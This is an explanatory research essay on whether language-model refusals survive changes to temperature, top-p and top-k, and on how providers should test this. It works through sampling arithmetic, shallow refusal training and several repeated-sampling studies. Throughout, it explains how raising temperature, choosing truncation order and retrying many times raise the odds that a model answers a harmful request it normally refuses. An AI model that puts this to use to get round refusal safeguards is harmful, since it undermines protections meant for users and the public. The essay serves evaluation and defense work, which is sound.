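# Do refusals hold when temperature and nucleus settings change, and how should providers test them?

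## How temperature and nucleus sampling change a refusal

A large language model continues a prompt by computing a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A second, much simpler program then picks one. Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and a response that declines is called a refusal. Whether a user sees a refusal therefore depends on both the probabilities, which training has shaped, and the rule for picking from them. That rule has adjustable values called sampling settings, and the best known are temperature and the nucleus cutoff (top-p). A provider, meaning an organisation that develops a model or serves it to others through a programming interface (API), sets the defaults, and many providers let users change them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can run it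 at any settings.

Researchers usually measure refusals at a single sampling setting. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2023 which reported that changing sampling settings alone weakened refusals in the open-weight models of that time. Models have changed a good deal since, and it is unsettled whether their refusals hold at extreme settings and how providers should test this. Both questions start from how the settings change the probabilities behind a refusal, which is fairly simple arithmetic.

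### From probabilities to text

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, explains that at each step the model computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, which are all positive and sum to one. The software selects a token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. Because each selected token affects the probabilities that follow, one unusual pick near the beginning can change the rest of the response.

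The simplest way to select a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number called the seed. Each token is assigned a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. The generator produces a number in that range, and the token whose stretch contains the number comes next.

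The same seed, text and probabilities therefore give the same token. But on a hosted service, the probabilities can vary. Hydari and Iqbal list several causes that setting a seed doesn't remove, including other requests in the same hardware batch, low-level numerical routines and changes of model version. Greedy decoding is also affected. Howard and colleagues note that their greedy decoding outputs occasionally diverged between runs, depending on what the serving software had cached.

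Temperature (T) reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If p_i is the model's own probability for token i, then its probability at temperature T is

`p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / sum_j p_j^(1/T)`

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the results add up to one. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, write temperature this way. The more common form divides the logits by T before the softmax. The two agree, because p_i is proportional to the exponential of the logit, and dividing an exponent by T amounts to raising the exponential to the power 1/T.

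At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 2 the formula takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results. This raises small probabilities relative to large ones, so a token that was 100 times as probable as another becomes only 10 times as probable. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability before rescaling, and a ratio of 100 grows to 10,000. The ranking of the tokens stays the same in each case. T = 0 would require dividing by zero, so software that accepts it normally switches to greedy decoding, the limit that the formula approaches as T shrinks. Typical defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026).

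Most serving software can also discard improbable tokens before drawing one, which is called truncation. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order from most to least probable until their probabilities sum to at least p, so the number kept varies. These tokens are called the nucleus. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. After either kind of truncation, the software divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they sum to one.

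Top-p and top-k sampling behave differently when the model is nearly certain of the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "2 + 2 =", after which the token "4" holds 99% of the probability. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only that token, whereas top-k at 50 also keeps 49 wrong answers. A firmly trained refusal is a similar case, because the model is nearly certain of the next token.

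### What can come instead of a refusal

Developers teach refusals in two main ways. In supervised training, they pair harmful requests with written refusals and adjust the model's parameters until such refusals become probable. In preference-based training, people or other models compare candidate responses, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred ones more probable. Both methods change the probabilities of tokens without removing any from the vocabulary, so a token that would begin an answer to a harmful request keeps a small probability.

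Sampled responses that depart from the refusal can differ greatly from one another, and lumping them together causes a good deal of confusion. Howard and colleagues gave human annotators a usable definition. A response is a refusal if the assistant declines the central request, openly or in effect. It is a non-refusal if the assistant attempts the request, even with warnings, or reports that it is impossible. In one edge case, a model declined a request for the medical records of Sherlock Holmes. The study's automated judges called this a refusal, but most of the human annotators disagreed.

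A non-refusal is not necessarily harmful. The request may have been innocent, or the model may have attempted a dangerous one and got everything wrong. A harmful answer is a non-refusal whose content could do damage. Deciding that takes a separate judgement, so Howard and colleagues label refusal and harmfulness separately. They use a panel of judge models, which are language models that sort responses into categories such as refusal, partial answer and answer. Judge models are unreliable at labelling degenerate output, which is text too incoherent or repetitive to count as either a refusal or an answer, so they run a separate detector for it.

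### One token of one refusal

In an invented example, a model has received a request it should refuse and is about to produce the first token. At T = 1, a token that starts a refusal (say, the first token of an apology) has probability 0.99, and one that starts an answer has probability 0.009. Another 100,000 tokens, all nonsense in this position, share the remaining 0.001 equally, so each has a one in a hundred million chance.

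Raising the temperature to 2 with no truncation mostly replaces the refusal with gibberish. At this temperature, we take the square root of each probability and divide by the new total. The refusing opening goes from 0.99 to about 0.995, and the answering opening from 0.009 to about 0.095. Each stray token goes from 0.00000001 to only 0.0001, but there are 100,000 of them, so together they come to 10. Dividing by the total of about 11.09 gives the refusing opening 9.0%, the stray tokens 90.2%, and the answering opening 0.86%, slightly less than it started with.

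Something similar happens to real models on ordinary tasks. La Rosa ran thirteen open-weight models on exam questions with plain temperature sampling, and six of them lost between 17 and 38 points of accuracy on one benchmark as temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The losses came from responses that reached the length limit or never stated an answer, and the share of wrong answers did not rise. The other seven models lost at most 10 points, so the temperature at which text breaks down varies a lot between models.

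At T = 2 without truncation, the nonsense tokens together outweigh both the refusing and answering openings. If only the top 20 tokens are allowed, both openings remain, along with 18 nonsense tokens whose weights add up to just 0.0018. The total weight is then 1.092, which gives the refusing opening a 91.1% chance, the answering opening 8.7% and nonsense 0.2%. The chance of an answering opening is nearly ten times the 0.9% at T = 1, because the higher temperature narrows the gap between the two openings. The refusing opening is 110 times as probable as the answering one at T = 1, but only 10.5 times as probable at T = 2, with or without truncation.

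Fixing the seed does not guarantee that a refusal will persist when the sampling settings change. Suppose the random number generator returns 0.95, and the tokens are laid out from 0 to 1 in order of probability. At T = 1, the refusing part of the range ends at 0.99, so 0.95 selects a refusing opening. At T = 2 with top-k 20, it ends at 0.911, so the same 0.95 selects the answering opening.

It is less clear how well a coherent first token predicts a coherent response. When the model is unsure of the next token, top-k still keeps all k candidates, and high temperature gives the poor ones a real chance of being sampled. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ten models write long texts at T = 2, and those written with top-k 50 were incoherent from the first paragraph. Combining cutoffs works better. Howard and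 colleagues ran three Qwen models at T = 2 with both top-k 20 and a top-p cutoff. For prompts that the models refuse under greedy decoding, at least 84% of the samples were still coherent refusals.

### Why the order of the steps matters

Top-k keeps the same set of tokens whether the software applies it before or after the temperature, because temperature never changes the ranking. The order does matter for top-p, which adds up probabilities that temperature changes. Descriptions of the method and widely used serving programs differ on which step comes first. Hydari and Iqbal define the nucleus using probabilities that the temperature has already flattened, while *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) defines it using the model's own probabilities and then applies the temperature inside it.

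In the example, the result depends on whether the sampler applies temperature or top-p first. If it applies a temperature of 2 and then top-p 0.9, the refusing and answering openings together hold less than 10% of the flattened probability, so the nucleus must also include about 89,000 stray tokens to reach 90%. If it applies top-p 0.9 first, it keeps only the refusing opening, which has an original probability of 0.99, and temperature then has no effect because there is only one token to choose from.

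| Steps, in order | Refusing opening | Answering opening | All stray tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 99.99% | 0.008% | under 0.001% |
| T = 1 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| T = 2 | 9.0% | 0.9% | 90.2% |
| T = 2 with top-k 20 (either order) | 91.1% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| T = 2, then top-p 0.9 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 89.1% |
| Top-p 0.9, then T = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Measurements on real models give results similar to the figure of 89,000 from the invented vocabulary. Roush and colleagues applied temperature first and found that, across ten models, the median nucleus at top-p 0.9 grew from 2 tokens at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2. At one step of one story written by Llama-3.1-8B, it grew from 4 tokens to 51,845. Howard and colleagues ran the same model at T = 2 with top-p 0.9 as the only cutoff, and their detector flagged 99.97% of the responses as degenerate.

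Truncating before applying temperature doesn't always preserve a refusal. It works in the example because the refusing opening starts with more than 90% of the probability. In a study of why models get stuck repeating themselves, Chen and Wang prove that, for a threshold above one half, top-p on the raw probabilities leaves a single token if and only if that token's probability reaches the threshold. If the refusing opening had a probability of 0.85 and the answering opening 0.14, top-p 0.9 would keep both. Even with truncation first, the answering opening would then have a 14% chance at T = 1 and a 29% chance at T = 2. With the example's original probabilities, raising top-p to 0.995 also keeps both openings, and the answering one returns to 8.7%.

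Roush and colleagues found that applying top-p before temperature only partly restored the quality of long texts. At T = 1, their median nucleus held 2 tokens but the mean was 73, because at uncertain steps the nucleus includes many low-ranked tokens before temperature is applied.

Combining two cutoffs can change the result again. Suppose a sampler applies T = 2, then top-k 20, then top-p 0.8 to whatever remains. After top-k, the refusing opening has 91.1%, which is more than 80%, so top-p removes the answering opening. With top-p 0.95 instead, the answering opening stays. A reader who knows only that a model was tested "at temperature 2" therefore knows very little about what the test did.

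### From one token to a whole response

All of this concerns a single token, but a response has hundreds. A model can begin as if to help and then decline two sentences later, or apologise and then comply. A model that departs from its usual opening may also still be refusing. For prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refuses under greedy decoding, Howard and colleagues found that 43% of samples at T = 2 departed from the greedy wording within four tokens. About half of those departures no longer matched any known refusal phrase, and the rest were refusals in other words.

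Some responses start to comply and then decline, but these seem uncommon, at least in greedy output. In the same study, they made up 4.3% of the greedy refusals that a list of known opening phrases had missed. Most of the others opened with deflection, pushback or unfamiliar refusal wording. So 8.7% is best read as the chance that a response in the example starts to comply. The chance that it ends up answering could be lower, or higher if later steps give a refusal more chances to turn into compliance.

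### Repeated draws

Users can also ask more than once. Let p now stand for the probability that a single response to a given prompt is a non-refusal. The chance that one response is anything else is 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance that all n of them are something else is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one non-refusal is

`1 - (1 - p)^n`

The any-of-n rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of n samples is a non-refusal. The figures below use the simplifying assumption that the first token in the example decides the whole response. At T = 1, the chance p that a single sample is a non-refusal is 0.009, so ten samples have an 8.6% chance of including at least one. At T = 2 with top-k 20, p is 0.087, and the chance over ten samples rises to about 60%. Under greedy decoding, the chance is zero for any n because every sample is the same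 refusal.

Raising the temperature and retrying partly substitute for each other. Ten draws at T = 1 are about as likely to produce at least one answering opening as one draw at T = 2 with top-k 20 (8.6% against 8.7%), and a hundred draws at T = 1 reach the same 60% as ten at the higher setting. In this example, a provider that caps the temperature but allows unlimited retries slows a determined user by a factor of about ten. The formula assumes independent draws, so each one needs a new seed.

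At T = 2 with no cutoff, 91% of first tokens are something other than the refusing opening, so a test that searched for apologies and scored everything else as a failure would wrongly report that refusals had collapsed. Counting only answering openings gives 0.86% per draw and 8.2% over ten draws, slightly lower than at T = 1. To separate degenerate text from answers, Howard and colleagues measure greedy-refusal preservation, which is the share of sampled responses that are still coherent refusals among prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding. Degenerate text lowers this share but does not count as a non-refusal in their any-of-n rate. Other studies report a flip rate, the share of prompts whose label changes at least once across repeated samples or settings, which also includes prompts that a model usually answers and occasionally refuses.

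An average non-refusal rate doesn't show how non-refusals are spread across prompts. If 100 prompts each have a non-refusal rate of 0.9% per response, the any-of-10 rate is 8.6%. If 99 of them always produce refusals and the last produces an answer nine times in ten, the average is still 0.9%, but the any-of-10 rate is 1%. In the first case, a user who keeps retrying has some chance with any request, while in the second, the provider has one failing prompt to find and address.

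## Why refusal training might carry over to other sampling settings

In the invented example, the refusing opening had a 99% chance at T = 1. If training makes refusing openings about that likely in real models, little probability is left for other openings, and refusals should survive most changes to the sampler's settings. This is the best argument that refusals will carry over, and good measurements support part of it.

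### How far training narrows the choice

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured roughly how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step. Their measure is called the branching factor, and it starts from entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. The entropy of one token is the average of −ln(p) over all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. If a response has N tokens and a total entropy of H, the branching factor is

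`B = exp(H / N)`

The name "branching factor" comes from picturing all possible responses as a tree. The quantity exp(H) is the number of equally likely responses that would be as unpredictable as the model's output. B is the number of branches a regular tree would need at every step to reach that number. A roll of a fair die has a branching factor of 6, while a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95.5% and 4.5% has a branching factor of about 1.2.

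The study compared base models, trained only to predict text, with aligned versions trained further to follow instructions and match human preferences. Most of the models were from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered exam questions, wrote stories and news, avoided banned words and continued strings of random characters. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 50 responses at T = 1 and top-p 0.9.

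Alignment cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall and up to tenfold at the start of a response, from 12 to 1.2. If those starting values held for ten tokens, the number of plausible openings would fall from about 62 billion to about six. Alignment also affected the branching factor far more than model size, model generation or prompt detail did. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-4B and, more mildly, in the OLMo-2 models.

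The branching factor usually falls further as a response goes on. This also happens in base models, and even on random strings, so alignment can't be the whole cause. To look for another cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text, which suggests that it falls because the model conditions on what it has already written.

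This is encouraging for refusals. A model has few plausible next tokens at the start of a response, where it usually commits to refusing or answering, and even fewer later on. However, a high-temperature sampler can put unlikely tokens into the text. A single unlikely token is much less disruptive than a block of random ones, but it may temporarily increase the number of plausible next tokens.

### Exam scores under four settings

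If aligned models have so few branches, changing the sampling settings should barely affect them. Yang and colleagues tested this on 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the researchers averaged 64 trials at each combination of two temperatures (0.6 and 1.0) and two top-p values (0.9 and 1.0, where 1.0 means no cutoff). Every model scored highest at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.9 and lowest at temperature 1.0 with top-p 1.0.

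| Model | Type | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 1.0, no cutoff | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | aligned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | aligned, long reasoning | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | aligned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |

According to the study's summary, aligned models typically vary by less than 10%, and base models by up to 31%. At each size, the aligned models held up better than the base model. But "typically" means two of the three aligned models, and the third lost slightly more than the larger base model. La Rosa's exam results, discussed earlier, also make it hard to believe that alignment protects accuracy in general.

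More importantly, the test measured exam answers, not refusals, and did not go above T = 1. Refusals may hold up better than exam scores, because one bad token can spoil the long chain of correct steps needed to solve a problem, while a model can refuse in many different words. But even a low failure rate matters for refusals. Losing one percentage point on an exam matters little, whereas a model that answers one harmful request in a hundred has a serious problem once users can retry.

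### What the branching factor misses

The branching factor is an average, so it reveals little about the rare alternatives that matter for a refusal. The study's settings make this worse, because Yang and colleagues calculated entropy from the probabilities that remain after truncation at top-p 0.9. If a token that opens a refusal has more than 90% of the probability, it is the only token left, and the branching factor at that step is exactly 1 regardless of how the remaining probability was divided among the other tokens.

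Suppose that at T = 1 one model starts to answer with probability 0.009, as in the earlier example, and another with probability 0.00009, and both otherwise start to refuse. Both have a branching factor of 1 on this measure, but at T = 2 with top-k 20, the first starts to answer 8.7% of the time and the second 0.9%. Even with a branching factor of 1.2, a higher temperature can make the less likely token more common. If that factor comes from the two-token choice above, the token's probability rises from 4.5% at T = 1 to about 18% at T = 2.

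Greedy decoding reveals even less. It picks the top-ranked token at each step, and temperature never changes which token ranks first after a given prefix, so a greedy refusal shows only that no alternative was more probable at any step. The output would be the same whether the refusing opening had a probability of 0.51 or 0.999999. Sampling can also produce prefixes that greedy decoding never reaches, and the greedy response doesn't show what the model does after them.

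In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found the same gap in practice when they studied unlearning, which is training a model to lose specific information. Models that seemed to have lost the information under greedy decoding still revealed it under repeated sampling.

### What training rewards

Little in training pushes the remaining probability of an answer low enough for refusals to hold at a higher temperature. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the average score of responses sampled at the settings used in training.

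Once answers are rare, training puts little pressure on the model to make them rarer. Suppose a refusal scores 1, an answer scores 0, and a single token decides between them. If the probability of answering is p, the expected reward is 1 − p. Cutting p from one in ten thousand to one in a million raises the expected reward by only about 0.0001, which is easily lost in the noise of training. At T = 2, however, the same cut lowers the chance of an answer from about 1% to 0.1%.

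Temperature scaling changes the odds of answering rather than refusing from r at T = 1 to r^(1/T) at temperature T. Keeping those odds below a limit ε therefore requires r to be below ε^T. For example, keeping them below one in a thousand at T = 2 requires r to be below one in a million, and nothing in the objective enforces this.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model (a KL penalty) to keep the text fluent and varied. With this penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the earlier model's odds of an answer by a fixed factor that depends on the difference in reward, so the odds can become very small but never reach zero. Supervised training on written refusals has a similar weakness because its loss, −ln of the refusal's probability at T = 1, is already close to zero once the refusal is nearly certain.

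Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard reinforcement learning is also limited by sampling, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. As training succeeds, bad outputs become rarer, so training directly corrects them less often. Their probability can still fall indirectly, when training makes other outputs more likely or suppresses similar ones.

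They illustrated this with a toy experiment in which DistilGPT2, a very small model, continued one prompt by at most two tokens. With outputs this short, they could calculate the exact probability of any word on a list made up mostly of swear words. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. The researchers' own method trains a second model to find low-scoring outputs and adds a loss that makes those outputs less likely. It kept reducing the probability to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward as the standard methods.

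Two models can therefore earn nearly the same reward while differing greatly in how much bad output remains. The experiment involved swear words in a tiny model, so it doesn't show how much remains after refusal training in a modern one. Ordinary sampling is a poor way to measure this, because an output with a one in ten thousand chance would appear in 500 samples only about 5% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that can estimate probabilities of that order from 500 samples, by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference.

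Refusals may still hold at high temperature. Training may well push the probability of an answer far below what the objective requires, because refusals generalise well. But that would be a side effect, and it could vary between models.

### Strong openings and weaker continuations

Refusal training also changes the start of a response more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied this in Llama-2 and Gemma models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma model's openings were about as uniform. They then compared each aligned model with its base model, token by token, on harmful answers. The two models' probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

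The first few words of a response strongly affected whether the rest was harmful. When the researchers started the base Llama model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though the model had no safety training. When they instead started aligned models' responses with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful responses rose from almost zero to over half as the given text grew longer.

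Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People don't write examples in which an assistant gives half of a harmful answer and then declines, so supervised training never covers that situation. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what would follow one. This is the same problem of unsampled outputs, but later in the response.

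Later work supports the finding and adds a second cause. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) paired each of 256 harmful instructions with a refusal and a harmful answer, then measured the probability that base Llama models gave to each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions for both kinds of response. A base model can thus already continue a refusal once one has begun, so training has little left to correct in the later tokens. Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks as the probabilities of those tokens approach 1. But the measured probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, so the proof describes an idealised version of what they measured.

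*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) also attributes the focus on early tokens to the KL penalty, since changing only a few of them can change behaviour while keeping the model close to its earlier version. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that supervised and preference-based training both concentrate their updates on early tokens because those tokens affect every later prediction. The explanations differ, but in both, training mostly affects the early tokens.

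Refusal training is strongest at the opening of a response, which usually determines whether the model refuses or answers. Once a model starts refusing, it tends to continue, which helps refusals hold when sampling settings change. But if the sampler picks an opening that begins to answer, the model also tends to continue, and it has had less training in switching to a refusal. A higher temperature makes such an opening more likely.

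A response still has some protection after its opening. Counts by Howard and colleagues showed that a response that departs from the usual wording is often still a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found an internal signal of harmful content well into a model's response, which became clearer as the response got longer. The signal was strong only when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn, and was much weaker at the tokens of the response itself. The model has some of the information needed to stop, but doesn't reliably act on it.

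How far the effect of training extends past the first tokens also depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) scored how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses at each position. Averaged over three models, the score at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 after standard preference training and 9.0 after training in stages. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that when the model is designed to assess the request in writing before deciding, the effect of training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, well past the first tokens.

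### Training refusals to survive sampling

No published method from 2025 or 2026 seems to train refusals specifically to hold across temperatures and nucleus cutoffs. Howard and colleagues reviewed the existing ways to protect refusals and listed separate safety classifiers and changes to decoding, but no training method of this kind.

In the nearest result, which is older, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model was trained to refuse from the start, and otherwise to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve the model's usefulness, they mixed in ordinary instructions paired with its own original responses.

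They then sampled responses to harmful instructions while varying temperature, top-k and top-p. The rate of harmful responses fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on one set of instructions and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

That is a large improvement from a small dataset, achieved without varying the sampling settings during training. It fits the idea that the model failed largely because it recovered poorly after a bad opening. But it is a single result on a 2023 model that failed badly before the training, and 11.3% is still a high rate. We don't know whether the same training would help a current model with much stronger refusals.

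Unlearning research offers a more direct tool. Scholten and colleagues added a loss that lowers the entropy of next-token probabilities on prompts about the information to be removed, and slightly raises it on other prompts so that ordinary responses stay varied. For refusals, this loss would penalise the probability left on alternative tokens somewhat more than expected reward does. An alternative with a probability of 0.0001 adds about 0.0009 to the entropy but lowers expected reward by only 0.0001. The entropy loss would need to be combined with a refusal loss, because a confident answer also has low entropy.

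The entropy loss's record in unlearning is a reason for caution. Scholten and colleagues report that it makes unlearning work much better under sampling. *Leak@k* (2025) later included it in a wider comparison, and the overall conclusion was that unlearning does not make models forget under sampled decoding.

A developer could also sample some of the training responses at a high temperature. In the invented example, training at T = 2 with top-k 20 would sample and penalise the answering opening about ten times as often as training at T = 1. The higher temperature might make the model refuse more harmless requests, which the developer would have to measure separately.

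## Repeated tests between temperature 0 and 1

If training leaves a small but unknown probability of harmful answers, the most direct way to estimate it is to send a model the same request many times and count the harmful answers. In the October revision of *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) did this with four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The 876 prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests, and had no added jailbreak text.

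Each model answered each prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), giving 20 responses per prompt per model and 70,080 in total. Larsen disabled top-p and top-k, so the samples at T = 1 come from the model's unaltered probabilities. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer (limited information with warnings) or full compliance.

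### How stable the refusals were

Larsen's main measure is the Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of a prompt's responses that carry its most common label:

`SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N`

One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers. The most common label covers 11 of the 20 responses, so the index is 0.55. A prompt scores 1 whether it gets 20 refusals or 20 full answers, so the index measures consistency and cannot show on its own whether responses are safe. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses share a label.

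The flip rate is more sensitive than the index, because one differing label among 20 counts as a flip while the index is still 0.95. Over all 20 responses, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average, ranging from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3. Only 6.7% to 12.0% were unstable by the index.

These pooled figures mix the effects of seed and temperature. To separate them, Larsen also counted flips among the five responses at each temperature.

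| Model | Flip rate, T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | Refusals, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Mean | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 82.9% |

The mean flip rate rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1. More than half of that rise had happened by T = 0.3, which is below most defaults, so a provider that lowers the temperature without switching to greedy decoding loses much of the stability greedy decoding offers. After T = 0.3, Llama's flip rate kept climbing, while Qwen 3's barely changed.

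A high refusal rate didn't mean stable refusals. Gemma refused least often and flipped least, while Qwen 3 refused most often but flipped more than Gemma at every temperature. Four models are too few to be evidence of a general trade-off, but they show that neither the refusal rate nor the flip rate can substitute for the other.

### More flips and fewer answers

Full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of responses. That is roughly half the rate across all settings, which was about 6% based on Larsen's label counts. The low rate at T = 1 seems odd because refusals were also least stable there, with the highest flip rate.

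Raising the temperature can lower compliance while making more prompts flip between answers and refusals, because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Suppose that at T = 1 a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 10 prompts and a 1% chance of answering each of 90 others, and that the first token decides whether it answers. Greedy decoding answers the first 10 every time and the other 90 never, so compliance is 10% and no prompt flips. At T = 1, compliance falls to 6.9%, but about 13.5% of the prompts flip across five seeds. The share of prompts answered at least once in five tries rises from 10% to about 14%.

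Average compliance can fall even as more prompts become answerable on a retry. The average combines losses on prompts that a model usually answers with gains on prompts that it usually refuses, so its direction depends on the size of each group and how far each group's compliance rate moves.

Larsen offers a different explanation, that responses at T = 1 may be less coherent and fail to engage with the request. None of the three labels covers degenerate output, so the judge had to assign any such text to one of them. If it labeled much of this text as refusals, the measured compliance rate would be lower than the rate among readable responses. Without a separate detector like the one Howard and colleagues used, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall in compliance each explanation accounts for.

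A prompt can count as a flip even if none of its responses fully comply. For example, a prompt that gets four refusals and one partial answer counts as a flip but doesn't add to the compliance rate.

Across the 20 responses, compliance was concentrated in relatively few prompts. Larsen found at least one full answer for 454 of the 3,504 pairs of prompt and model, an any-of-20 rate for full compliance of 13%. If the average rate of 6% had applied equally to every prompt, about 70% of the pairs would have produced an answer. Among the 454 pairs, the median expected number of tries to a first answer was two. Twenty responses are too few to reliably detect prompts with a one in a thousand chance of an answer, so this test would usually count them as perfectly stable.

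Other studies also find that average results can change little while results for individual prompts change more. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines attack success, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer, in Llama 2 models. Average success on single attempts changed little across sampling settings, though it rose more clearly in the 7B chat model than in the 13B one. As temperature rose, however, success probabilities varied much more between prompts, and fewer prompts had a success rate statistically indistinguishable from zero.

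*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares T = 0 with T = 0.7 over five seeds. The higher temperature always raised the average harmfulness score for Llama-based models and had no discernible effect for Mistral-based ones. Whether a higher temperature raises or lowers the average seems to depend on the model, the prompts and the scorer, so the fall Larsen found at T = 1 shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

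### What the flips consist of

The statistical test behind the temperature effect is less impressive than it looks. Larsen reports a Friedman statistic of 396.81, with p below 0.001. The accompanying effect size, Kendall's W, is only 0.038. W would be 1 if the four temperatures came in the same order of stability for every prompt, and 0 if there were no consistent order. For n cases and k temperatures, the two are linked by

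`chi² = n × (k − 1) × W`

With 3,504 prompt-model pairs and four temperatures, even a W of 0.038 gives a test statistic of about 400, so the tiny p-value mostly reflects the sample size.

A small W was to be expected, because most prompts have the same label in every response, which leaves the temperatures tied. Temperature makes little difference to a typical prompt, but its effect could still be large for the prompts whose labels change, and those are the ones that matter to someone who can retry.

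The choice of labels matters more. Merging partial answers with full compliance cuts the pooled flip rate from 24.9% to 17.8%, and merging them with refusals cuts it to 11.4%. Howard and colleagues count attempts with warnings as non-refusals, so 17.8% matches their definition more closely.

Together, the three figures show that 13.5% of all prompts moved only between refusals and partial answers, since they stop flipping when those two labels are merged. Another 7.1% moved only between partial and full answers. That leaves 4.3% of prompts that drew at least one outright refusal and at least one full answer. Saying that "a quarter of prompts flip" can therefore mislead, because most of those prompts never drew both an outright refusal and a full answer.

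Some of the flips also depend on who is judging. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The two judges gave the same label 89.1% of the time. But both judges used the refusal label for most responses, so they would have agreed about 71% of the time even if they had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

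`kappa = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62`

By the usual conventions that is substantial agreement, but many of the disagreements are between full compliance and refusal, the distinction that matters most here. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 2,915 responses as full compliance, and the Llama judge called 940 of them refusals. The reverse happened only six times. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that this drop isn't a clean estimate of judge error, because the filter also removes borderline responses that really did vary.

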